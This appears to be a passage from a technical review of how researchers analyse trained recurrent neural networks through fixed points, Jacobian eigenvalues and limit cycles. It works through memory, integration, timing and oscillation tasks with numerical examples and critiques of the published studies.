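Some of the discarded networks may have had the usual structure, because a search can miss fixed points. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a result from topology, gives a partial check. If a continuous-time network has bounded activity and no marginal fixed points, the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. (In discrete time, the same rule holds if we count only real eigenvalues above 1.) The 27-point structure passes, since 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, although a search can pass and still have missed points. The 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found in their three-bit network give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so their search must have missed at least seven points, unless some of the 26 were only slow points.

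Tuning the training settings may also have made the networks more alike. A network trained with a poor learning rate might still solve the task in a less common way, but the search would tend to exclude it. Tuning was reasonable because the aim was to compare networks that work well, but the resulting population isn't a random sample of all the networks that can do the task.

### Integration with one slow mode or many

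For the integration task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in every architecture. They drew a graph for this task too, connecting each fixed point to its nearest neighbour. When they compared the graphs, the networks clustered strongly by activation function but not by architecture, so the agreement was weaker than for the memory task.

A nearest-neighbour graph of points on a line can change even when the line doesn't, which may explain some of this. Suppose a search returns four points at positions 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3. Connecting each to its nearest neighbour gives an unbroken chain. If the third point were at 2.3 instead, the graph would split into two pairs. The points' positions depend on where the optimizer stopped as well as on the network.

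The linearized networks differed more clearly. To count the modes that take part in integration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recomputed the response to an input of size 1. Vanilla networks needed only one mode, with an eigenvalue of about 1. In the gated networks, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and integration was spread over many modes. The researchers describe both as essentially the same strategy with a different number of dimensions, which seems fair for the output but not for the spectrum. A search for a single slow eigenvalue with a wide gap below it would succeed in the vanilla networks and probably fail in the gated ones.

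The equations suggest where the extra eigenvalues come from. An Update Gate RNN computes its next state as

h(t) = g · h(t−1) + (1 − g) · c

where g is the gate and c is the new content. If every gate were fixed at 0.97 and c did not depend on the state, the Jacobian would be 0.97 times the identity, and all the eigenvalues would be 0.97. Gated networks can therefore have many slow modes before the task has shaped them.

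When eigenvalues crowd together, the number of modes that carry a signal is not a robust quantity. Compare these two Jacobians, which differ by an error of size 0.01:

J₁ = [0.98, 0; 0, 0.97]

J₂ = [0.98, 0.01; 0.01, 0.97]

Both Jacobians are symmetric, so every eigenvalue has a condition number of 1, and the error moves the eigenvalues by only about 0.006. But the error rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. An input to unit 1 excites one mode in the first network and two in the second, where they contribute 72% and 28% of the initial response. After ten steps, the activity of unit 1 is 0.82 in both networks. The combined response of the slow modes is therefore safer to report than the number of modes.

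In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) repeated the integration task with vanilla networks of 25 to 35 units. Every network formed an approximate line attractor regardless of seed, but the second-largest eigenvalue, and with it the spectral gap, varied from network to network. The length of the slow mode's left eigenvector also varied. Under the usual scaling, this length is the condition number of the slow mode's eigenvalue, which measures how sensitive the eigenvalue is to perturbations.

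The networks' errors on inputs designed to add up to zero varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. These errors correlated only weakly with the eigenvalue and eigenvector measurements. Longer training reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

### Different spectra for AND, OR, XOR and a flip-flop

In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Cecilia Jarne kept the architecture fixed and found more variety. She trained vanilla tanh networks, mostly with 50 units, on four tasks with two inputs. For AND, OR and XOR, the network receives a pulse on one input, both or neither, then has to hold the right answer. In the flip-flop task, a pulse on one input switches the output on and a pulse on the other switches it off. For each task, she trained more than 20 networks from each of two kinds of random initial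 weights, for a total of more than 160.

Jarne compared the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix W. These are also the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at rest, because the networks have no constant term and the slope of tanh at zero is 1. They describe how a network leaves its resting state, which can be very different from how it behaves once it has stored an answer. A single unit shows this:

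h(t) = tanh(1.5 h(t−1))

The eigenvalue at rest is 1.5, so the resting state is unstable. The unit settles instead at 0.86 or −0.86, where the eigenvalue is 0.39 and displacements die out within a few steps. An eigenvalue outside the unit circle at rest therefore helps create a stable memory at a different fixed point.

In more than 70% of the AND and XOR networks, at least three eigenvalues of W were outside the unit circle, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. The real eigenvalue generally corresponded to a constant pattern of activity for the "on" answer, and the complex pair to an oscillation for "off". In up to a fifth of the networks, the reverse was true. About 10% had only real eigenvalues outside the circle and no slow oscillation. A few had more than two complex pairs.

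The way networks produced the "off" answer was particularly variable. In some networks the activity decayed to zero. In others it settled at a non-zero pattern or kept oscillating, and the output weights cancelled it. The output was the same in each case, so training did not favor any of them.

The initial weights also affected the spectrum. An OR network needs only one eigenvalue with a real part above 1, and networks that started from ordinary random matrices most often had exactly one eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Those that started from orthogonal matrices usually had three. All the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, so a small change during training can push a complex pair outside it. The inputs may never excite the resulting oscillation, so an analyst who saw only the spectrum could easily infer an oscillation that plays no part in the task.

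Jarne doesn't think these results contradict the population study. In her view, networks consistently need at least one real eigenvalue or complex pair outside the circle for each active state the task requires, but the number and positions of the eigenvalues can vary. In preliminary work on the three-bit memory task, she again found eight fixed points, but their arrangement differed from network to network.

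### A few mechanisms for each timing task

Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three other tasks, with 20 to 50 units and otherwise identical settings:

- In delayed discrimination, the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay.
- In interval discrimination, it compares two lengths of time.
- In interval reproduction, it measures the time between a Ready pulse and a Set pulse, then waits equally long before producing a Go pulse.

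The networks solved each task with several different mechanisms. In delayed discrimination, for example, some networks stored the first pulse at a slow point, and others stored it in a limit cycle whose position depended on the pulse. The delay varied, so the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, but the limit-cycle networks still answered correctly.

The timing tasks rely on activity that is still changing, much of which a list of fixed points would miss. Turner and colleagues therefore ran each network for much longer than a trial, merged trajectories that converged, and compressed the result into a small graph of states, inputs and outputs. For interval reproduction, four graphs covered 93% of the networks. Four covered 88% for interval discrimination, and eight covered 69% for delayed discrimination.

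These figures depend partly on the method. Whether two trajectories count as merged depends on a threshold, and a stricter one would give more detailed graphs and probably more types. The compression also removes the time between events, so networks of the same type can have different time constants. The fixed-point graphs of the population study are similar in both respects, and they also group networks regardless of speed.

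Architecture changed how common each mechanism was. Some mechanisms appeared in all three architectures trained on interval reproduction (vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs), but the most common one among the GRUs was rare or absent among the 400 vanilla networks. A mechanism's dominance in one architecture may therefore reflect the architecture more than the task.

### How much the task fixes the eigenvalues

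Turner and colleagues describe their results as only superficially opposite to those of the population study. They suggest that the earlier tasks require an informative output at every step, while theirs require one only at the end. A linear example from their paper shows how much difference this can make. A network with two units follows h(t) = Wh(t−1), starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) two steps later. All four of these matrices solve the task exactly:

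| W | Eigenvalues | State two steps after the deadline | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0; 2, 0.5] | 0 and 0.5 | (0, 0.25) | Fast decay |
| [0, 0; 1, 1] | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | Perfect memory |
| [0, 0; 0.5, 2] | 0 and 2 | (0, 4) | Instability |
| [0.5, −0.25; 1, 0.5] | 0.5 ± 0.5i | (−0.25, 0) | Damped rotation |

The eigenvalues differ completely because the task doesn't constrain the network after the second step, so an eigenvalue can be almost anything. If the network also had to stay at (0, 1) for one more step, then (0, 1) would have to be an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and working through the four entries would leave only the second matrix.

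The same thing happens in nonlinear networks. Of 10,000 two-unit tanh networks trained to go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten units of time, some had a stable fixed point near the target, others had a limit cycle, and in a third group the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero. With ReLU units instead of tanh, the limit cycles disappeared.

Their explanation doesn't cover every case. The decision network of Mante and colleagues had to produce an output only at the end of the stimulus, yet it accumulated evidence along a slow curve. The eigenvalues of the AND and XOR networks varied even though those networks had to hold their outputs. Requiring an output at every step constrains only the activity that the output weights can read. With one output and 50 units, much of the remaining activity can oscillate or decay without affecting the output.

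Tests outside the training range can separate mechanisms that look the same within it. In interval reproduction, Turner and colleagues delayed the Set pulse beyond 50 steps, the longest interval used in training. Some networks produced a Go pulse without it because their state was already moving towards that output, while others kept circling on a limit cycle until Set arrived. Jarne found a similar divergence when she gave AND networks a second pulse they had not been trained to handle. When a pulse arrived at one input while the output was on, the next state varied between networks.

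Whether two networks have "the same solution" therefore depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The fixed-point graph may be enough to predict how a memory network switches between answers. Predicting how long a switch takes or how the network responds to a new input requires the Jacobian's eigenvalues and, for large inputs, the full nonlinear network.

### Agreement that comes from training

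Trained networks can reach the same solution because the task has only one or because the training method keeps finding the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, separate these explanations in a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A linear network receives a pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay, and its output at all other times doesn't matter.

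For all but the shortest delays, the best network for keeping the weights small has a single slow mode, with a continuous-time eigenvalue approaching 0. Its Jacobian is symmetric, so that eigenvalue has a condition number of 1. A long feedforward chain is much better for keeping the activity small. In the chain constructed for this purpose, each of N units decays at rate N/T, where T is the delay. With 100 units and a delay of 10, every eigenvalue is −10, giving a time constant of 0.1. The network holds the stimulus a hundred times longer than that, and its repeated eigenvalue is extremely sensitive to small errors.

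The same task can therefore be solved with a slow eigenvalue that is as robust as possible or a fast one that is as fragile as possible. Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the single slow mode. Training this way from many seeds would give consistent results, but that wouldn't show that the task requires a slow mode. A brain under pressure to save energy could use something closer to the chain, although Qian and Pehlevan also found that the networks with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise.

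Training can also find less common solutions if researchers steer it away from the usual ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalizes each new network if a linear combination of the earlier networks' activity can predict its own. The new networks performed standard neuroscience tasks without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They stored information in activity patterns that changed over time, and some handled difficult conditions outside the training range better than the usual networks. This is strong evidence that slow modes often come from a bias in training, not from a requirement of the task.

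In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues examined which conditions make networks more alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, varying task difficulty, network size, the penalties on the weights and how strongly training reshapes the network's internal activity. They compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights separately. Harder tasks made the dynamics more similar but the weights less similar. Larger networks and penalties that simplify the weights made networks more alike on all three measures.

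Difficulty has opposite effects on the variability of dynamics and weights, so how variable the solutions are depends on what researchers compare. Networks with different weights can also have the same eigenvalues. For any rotation Q, the Jacobians J and QJQᵀ have identical eigenvalues and condition numbers, though their entries can be quite different. Researchers therefore have to compare the spectra directly to learn how much they vary.

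### What an average over seeds can hide

Studies that train many networks often report an average spectrum, which can hide differences between networks. The eigenvalue plot in the population study sorts each network's eigenvalues by size and averages them across fixed points and seeds, with a band for the standard error. Suppose the second eigenvalue is 0.99 in half of 30 networks and 0.59 in the other half. The plot would show an average of 0.79 with a standard error of about 0.04. The band would be narrow because the average is estimated precisely, even though no network's second eigenvalue is near 0.79.

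*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* averages more heavily. The study used brain scans from 92 people, about half of them with schizophrenia, and trained five networks per person on working memory tasks. A penalty pulled the recurrent weights towards a pattern derived from that person's scan. For each of two memory periods, the researchers took the largest eigenvalue modulus at each of the 100 slowest points. They then averaged 2,500 of these moduli, across the points, five versions of the task and five seeds, to get one value per person for each period.

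People whose scans showed a sharper separation between sensory and association areas had lower averages, with rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 in the two memory periods. The paper interprets this as more stable memory. The correlations are moderately strong evidence that the averages differ, but the same average can come from very different networks. These are hypothetical examples with one modulus for each seed:

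| Largest modulus in the five seeds | Average | What the linearized networks do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 in all five | 1.01 | All drift away slowly, with a time constant of about 100 steps |
| 1.00 in four, 1.05 in one | 1.01 | Four are marginal and one leaves with a time constant of about 20 steps |
| 0.99 in four, 1.09 in one | 1.01 | Four are stable and one leaves with a time constant of about 12 steps |

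If a single seed per person produced a lower average, it would be wrong to conclude that the networks in general had more stable memories. The standard deviations in the study's plots help, but they wouldn't distinguish this case from a moderate spread across all five seeds. Plotting each seed separately would show the difference.

Averaging over slow points raises a different problem because it mixes stable points with saddles, which have different roles. In the three-bit memory task, the saddles lie between the stable memories, and each has an eigenvalue above 1. A search that found more saddles would raise the average even if the memories were just as stable. A lower average could therefore mean that the memories became more stable, the saddles became less unstable, or the search found fewer saddles. Reporting the two kinds of points separately would show which happened.

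The networks with lower averages also tended to learn the task better (the correlation between the separation in the scan and the task loss was −0.61), and their slow points moved less. Some of the difference in eigenvalues could therefore reflect how far training had progressed or how close the points were to true fixed points. Comparing networks at the same task loss and with the same speed limit would help separate these effects from that of the connectivity pattern.

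## Sine wave generators: from complex eigenvalues to oscillation

A network that produces a sine wave may never come close to a fixed point, because its state keeps circling at a distance. Sussillo and Barak raised this problem for their own sine wave generator, but found that the complex eigenvalues at its fixed points matched the output frequencies very well. A complex pair of eigenvalues can accompany at least three kinds of oscillation, and how far to trust such a match depends on which kind the network produces.

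### Ringing, noise and limit cycles

At a stable fixed point, a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues produces a damped oscillation. After a perturbation, the state spirals back to the fixed point.

Noise can sustain an oscillation that would otherwise decay. Suppose a two-dimensional state rotates by 18 degrees and shrinks by 1% at every step, so the eigenvalues have modulus 0.99 and the period is 20 steps. Without noise, a perturbation fades to 1% of its initial size in about 460 steps. If both coordinates receive independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, each coordinate oscillates indefinitely with a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.71.

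A limit cycle needs no noise, and the fixed point inside it is usually unstable.

Noise-driven ringing and a noisy limit cycle can look alike on a plot of the output, but if the noise is removed, the ringing dies away while the limit cycle continues. Doubling the noise doubles the size of the ringing but hardly changes the size of a strongly attracting limit cycle. Ringing states also cluster around the fixed point, while limit-cycle states form a loop with a hole in the middle.

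We can run these tests on a trained network, but we can't switch off the noise in a brain. Fitting a linear model to the recordings doesn't distinguish ringing from a limit cycle either. If the recording is long and steady, a least-squares fit can't produce an eigenvalue with modulus above 1, so a fitted pair just inside the unit circle is compatible with both.

### How many cycles fit into a time constant

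Ringing is visible only if the state completes a reasonable part of a cycle before it decays. The number of cycles per time constant is

|arg λ| / (2π |log|λ||)

where arg λ is the angle of the eigenvalue in radians. If this number is C, the amplitude shrinks by a factor of e^(1/C) in each cycle.

| Modulus | Period in steps | Cycles per time constant | Amplitude left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
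| 0.854 | 62 | 0.10 | 0.006% |
| 0.707 | 8 | 0.36 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 5.0 | 82% |

The eigenvalue pair in the top row, which a tiny error created in the earlier two-unit matrix, would look like plain decay. Below about 0.3 cycles per time constant, less than 4% of a mode's amplitude survives a full cycle, so calling it an oscillation would be misleading. Even a mode with many cycles per time constant produces a visible oscillation only if the inputs excite it and the output weights pick it up.

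When a complex pair is close to the unit circle, errors in the eigenvalue affect its damping more than its frequency. For the pair with modulus 0.99 and a period of 100 steps, moving the eigenvalue by 0.005 changes the period by at most about 8%, but the number of cycles per time constant can be anywhere from 0.66 to 2. An error of slightly more than 0.01 could make the pair unstable.

### Why the output can have a different frequency

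A two-variable model in continuous time shows what happens away from the fixed point. Let r be the distance from it and θ the angle around it:

r′ = μr − r³

θ′ = ω + br²

At r = 0, the Jacobian has eigenvalues μ ± iω because the terms in r² and r³ are negligible nearby. If μ is positive, small displacements grow toward a stable limit cycle, the circle r = √μ, where r′ is zero. On this circle r² equals μ, so the state rotates at an angular frequency of ω + bμ instead of ω.

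With ω = 20 radians per second, the eigenvalues always give a frequency of 3.18 Hz, but the output can have quite different frequencies.

| μ | b | Frequency from the eigenvalues | Frequency of the limit cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.18 Hz | 3.25 Hz |
| 1 | 4 | 3.18 Hz | 3.82 Hz |
| 1 | −4 | 3.18 Hz | 2.55 Hz |
| 2.5 | −8 | 3.18 Hz | 0 |

In the last row, the state doesn't turn once it reaches the circle, so every point on the circle is a fixed point and the output is constant.

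The relative error in the frequency is bμ/ω, which is small when μ is small, unless b is large. A slightly unstable pair, with many cycles per time constant, therefore predicts the output frequency better than a strongly unstable one. With b = 4, the error is 2% at 32 cycles per time constant and 20% at 3.2.

The constant b also controls how a kick affects the timing of the oscillation. If a kick raises r 10% above its value on the limit cycle, the state turns faster until r returns to that value, and it ends up permanently ahead by b log 1.1 radians, or about 22 degrees for b = 4. A radial kick can have this lasting effect along the cycle only because the linearization on the cycle is non-normal. The Jacobian at the fixed point, [μ, −ω; ω, μ], is normal and doesn't contain b, so measuring non-normality only at the fixed point would miss the effect.

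A stable pair of complex eigenvalues doesn't rule out a limit cycle either. If the first equation is r′ = −0.1r + r³ − r⁵, the fixed point is stable, and small perturbations cause oscillations that die out. But a perturbation that takes r beyond 0.34 sends the state to a stable limit cycle at r = 0.94. The analyst has to simulate the network from states well away from the fixed point to find this cycle.

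### One fixed point for each frequency

Sussillo and Barak trained a generator with 200 units and a constant input that selected one of 51 frequencies. They searched for fixed points separately at each input and found one in the middle of each oscillation, with two unstable dimensions and 198 stable ones. In each case, the imaginary part of the unstable pair of eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency.

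Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the task in their large population of networks. The input set a frequency between 0.01 and 0.05 cycles per step (periods of 100 to 20 steps). The state followed a roughly circular path for each input, and the circles were separated along a third dimension. Each commanded frequency again had a single fixed point, with one slightly unstable pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle matched the commanded frequency well.

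Some of this agreement would be hard to avoid. If the oscillation lies on a smooth surface without holes, topology requires at least one fixed point inside the closed orbit. If there is only one and it isn't marginal, it can't be a saddle with a single unstable direction. It could still have been stable, as in the example with r⁵, so its instability is informative. The close match in frequency is more informative because topology doesn't require it.

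The eigenvalue frequencies didn't exactly match the commanded frequencies. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged the eigenvalue frequencies within each architecture, they found small but systematic differences between architectures, and likewise between activation functions. They attribute the gap to the higher-order terms that linearization drops. In the r and θ model, the gap is bμ. Two architectures can therefore produce the same sine wave with different eigenvalues at the fixed point if their nonlinear terms make up the difference.

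The plots probably overstate how much individual networks differ between architectures. The shaded bands again show standard errors, which with 30 seeds are about 5.5 times smaller than the standard deviation between networks. Suppose two architectures had mean eigenvalue frequencies of 0.0300 and 0.0315 cycles per step, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The bands would extend only 0.0004 on either side of each mean, so they would not overlap. But if one network were drawn from each architecture, the one from the architecture with the lower mean would have the higher frequency about 30% of the time.

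The study also left out LSTMs with ReLU units, which account for 12 of the 96 configurations and 360 of the 2,880 networks, because they didn't train effectively on this task. The claim that all architectures find the same solution therefore applies only to the combinations of architecture and activation function that learned the task. If the other architectures' averages include both activation functions, the missing ReLU networks could also explain some of the apparent difference between LSTMs and the rest.

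### A 100-unit generator reduced to two dimensions

Marraffa and colleagues looked for the limit cycle itself in a 100-unit tanh network that Krause had trained to produce sine waves. At a constant input, the network has a fixed point with one unstable complex pair of eigenvalues, and the other eigenvalues are stable and well separated from that pair. The fixed point's unstable manifold is therefore two-dimensional. They fitted this manifold with the method they used for the decision network, using a cubic polynomial for its shape and a sixth-order polynomial for the flow on it.

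The fitted flow has a limit cycle that attracts the trajectories on the surface. With the input set for 1.9 Hz, the cycle's frequency is 1.92 Hz in the reduced model and 1.91 Hz in the full network. Both are frequencies of the oscillation at full amplitude, so their agreement supports the nonlinear model but doesn't test whether the eigenvalues at the fixed point would predict the same frequency.

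The trajectory error was about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for the decision network with its sensory input on. The surface fitted well, with a shape error of about 0.02, so the difference must come mainly from the motion on the surface. One possible cause is a gradual loss of synchrony. Two oscillations whose frequencies differ by 0.01 Hz move apart by 3.6 degrees per second. If they start together, their separation averages half the radius of the cycle over a run of about 16 seconds, or 30 cycles, even if both trace the same circle. A small error in how fast the state leaves the fixed point would also shift the phase from the start.

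A large trajectory error is therefore less serious for a sine wave generator than for a decision network, where the reduced model has to end at the right choice. Measuring the errors in frequency, amplitude and phase separately would show whether loss of synchrony fully explains the trajectory error. Marraffa and colleagues also fitted a single model to a range of inputs, with frequencies up to 3.9 Hz in their examples. Its frequencies matched the full network's to within about 0.1, which is less precise than the fit at a single input.

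### A memory in the timing of an oscillation

Networks can also develop oscillations that training did not explicitly require. Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, gave networks a reference oscillation from recordings of rat hippocampus, followed by one of two brief stimuli. The output had to oscillate roughly in phase with the reference after one stimulus and half a cycle out of phase after the other. A network could do this by passing on the reference or reversing its sign, without generating its own rhythm.

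Some networks stored the stimulus in the average activity of their units. Others generated an internal oscillation and stored the stimulus in its phase relative to the reference. Which method a network learned depended on the training setup and the initial weights. Networks that started with an unstable complex pair were generally more likely to use the phase. Networks whose recurrent weights had rank one couldn't generate an oscillation, because a real matrix of rank one has no complex eigenvalues.

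The input keeps changing while the reference is on, so the usual definition of a fixed point doesn't apply. Pals and colleagues replaced the recorded reference with a pure sine wave and sampled the network's state once per cycle. The function that takes each sampled state to the next is called a Poincaré map. An oscillation that repeats with the reference corresponds to a fixed point of this map, and the eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian there, called Floquet multipliers, determine whether the oscillation is stable. In their main example, a 512-unit network with rank-two weights, they found two stable limit cycles, one for each stimulus.

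An analyst who set the reference to zero would find a fixed point at the origin. A complex pair there could correctly suggest that the network generates its own oscillation, but the analyst would miss the two memories, because they exist only when the reference is on. A simplified equation for the phase difference ψ between the internal oscillation and the reference shows why:

ψ′ = Δ − K sin 2ψ

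Here Δ is the difference between the two natural frequencies and K is the coupling strength. If |Δ| < K, there are two stable phase differences half a cycle apart, separated by unstable ones, as on a slow ring with two stable points. Without the reference, K is zero and no phase is preferred. If |Δ| > K, the phase keeps slipping and the memory is lost.

The full network also kept both memories only for certain combinations of reference frequency and amplitude. At low frequencies, for example, the amplitude also had to be low. Pals and colleagues found these limits from the Floquet multipliers and could not have found them from fixed points computed with the reference off.

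Other networks have developed limit cycles on tasks that didn't require oscillating output. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), training left the activity unconstrained during long parts of a memory task. The networks stored information at stable fixed points, on stable limit cycles or using a combination of both. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (2025), networks trained on a timing task had prominent limit cycles only if they had gone through a preliminary shaping stage.

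### Switching between four rhythms

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four frequency bands. A 0.1-second pulse selected the band, and the network then had to maintain the rhythm for several seconds without input. These networks had to sustain all four rhythms under the same update rule, unlike the sine wave generators. The output was the average activity of all the units, and training rewarded only the share of the output's power in the chosen band.

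In one network, they searched for fixed points near the average activity during two of the rhythms, beta (14–29 Hz) and gamma (30–50 Hz). They found a different fixed point for each rhythm, both with one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. They then ran the network for 5 seconds without input or noise, starting from each rhythm's average activity.

| Rhythm | Modulus of the pair | Frequency from the eigenvalues | Peak frequency of the output | Cycles per time constant |
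|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1.008 | 27.7 Hz | 26.6 Hz | 3.5 |
| Gamma | 1.011 | 34.4 Hz | 32.0 Hz | 3.1 |

The last column is calculated from the published moduli and frequencies. The oscillations continued without noise, so they weren't noise-driven ringing. The output frequency was 4% lower than the eigenvalues imply for beta and 7% lower for gamma. These differences, 1.1 and 2.4 Hz, are too large to be explained by the resolution of the spectrum, which is about 0.2 Hz for 5 seconds of activity. In the r and θ model, they would correspond to b of about −0.9 and −1.4, although the model is only a rough guide at this distance from the fixed point.

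Yamaguti and Nakamura conclude that the linear instability approximately sets the frequency of the limit cycle. This is reasonable for these two rhythms, but the error could matter near the edge of a frequency band. If the eigenvalues gave 31 Hz and the output were 7% slower, the fixed-point analysis would predict gamma while the network produced beta at 28.8 Hz.

They also tested how this network changes frequency. The units' average activity differs between the two rhythms, and so do their slopes. They kept the weights fixed and gradually changed the slopes from their beta values to their gamma values, and the frequency of the dominant unstable pair moved continuously from one band to the other. This supports the idea that shifting the average activity changes the oscillation's frequency, at least in this network.

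The switch from alpha (8–13 Hz) to beta worked differently across the 20 networks. In seven, the alpha oscillation of individual units became much weaker. In the other thirteen, the units kept oscillating in the alpha band, but at different phases, so their oscillations cancelled in the average. In one of these thirteen, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as large during the beta rhythm as during the alpha rhythm, yet the alpha component practically disappeared from the output.

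Two units are enough to show how an output can have a frequency that neither unit mainly follows:

unit 1 = cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ

unit 2 = −cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ

Both units oscillate mainly at the frequency of θ, but their average is 0.3 cos 2θ, which oscillates twice as fast. If θ turned at 10 Hz, the units would be in the alpha band and the output in the beta band. The thirteen networks may or may not use harmonics in this way, but the example shows that an exact match between an eigenvalue and the limit cycle wouldn't be enough to predict the output. The analyst also has to check how the units' phases combine. This check has to be repeated in several networks, because any one of the 20 would have shown only one of the two ways of suppressing alpha.
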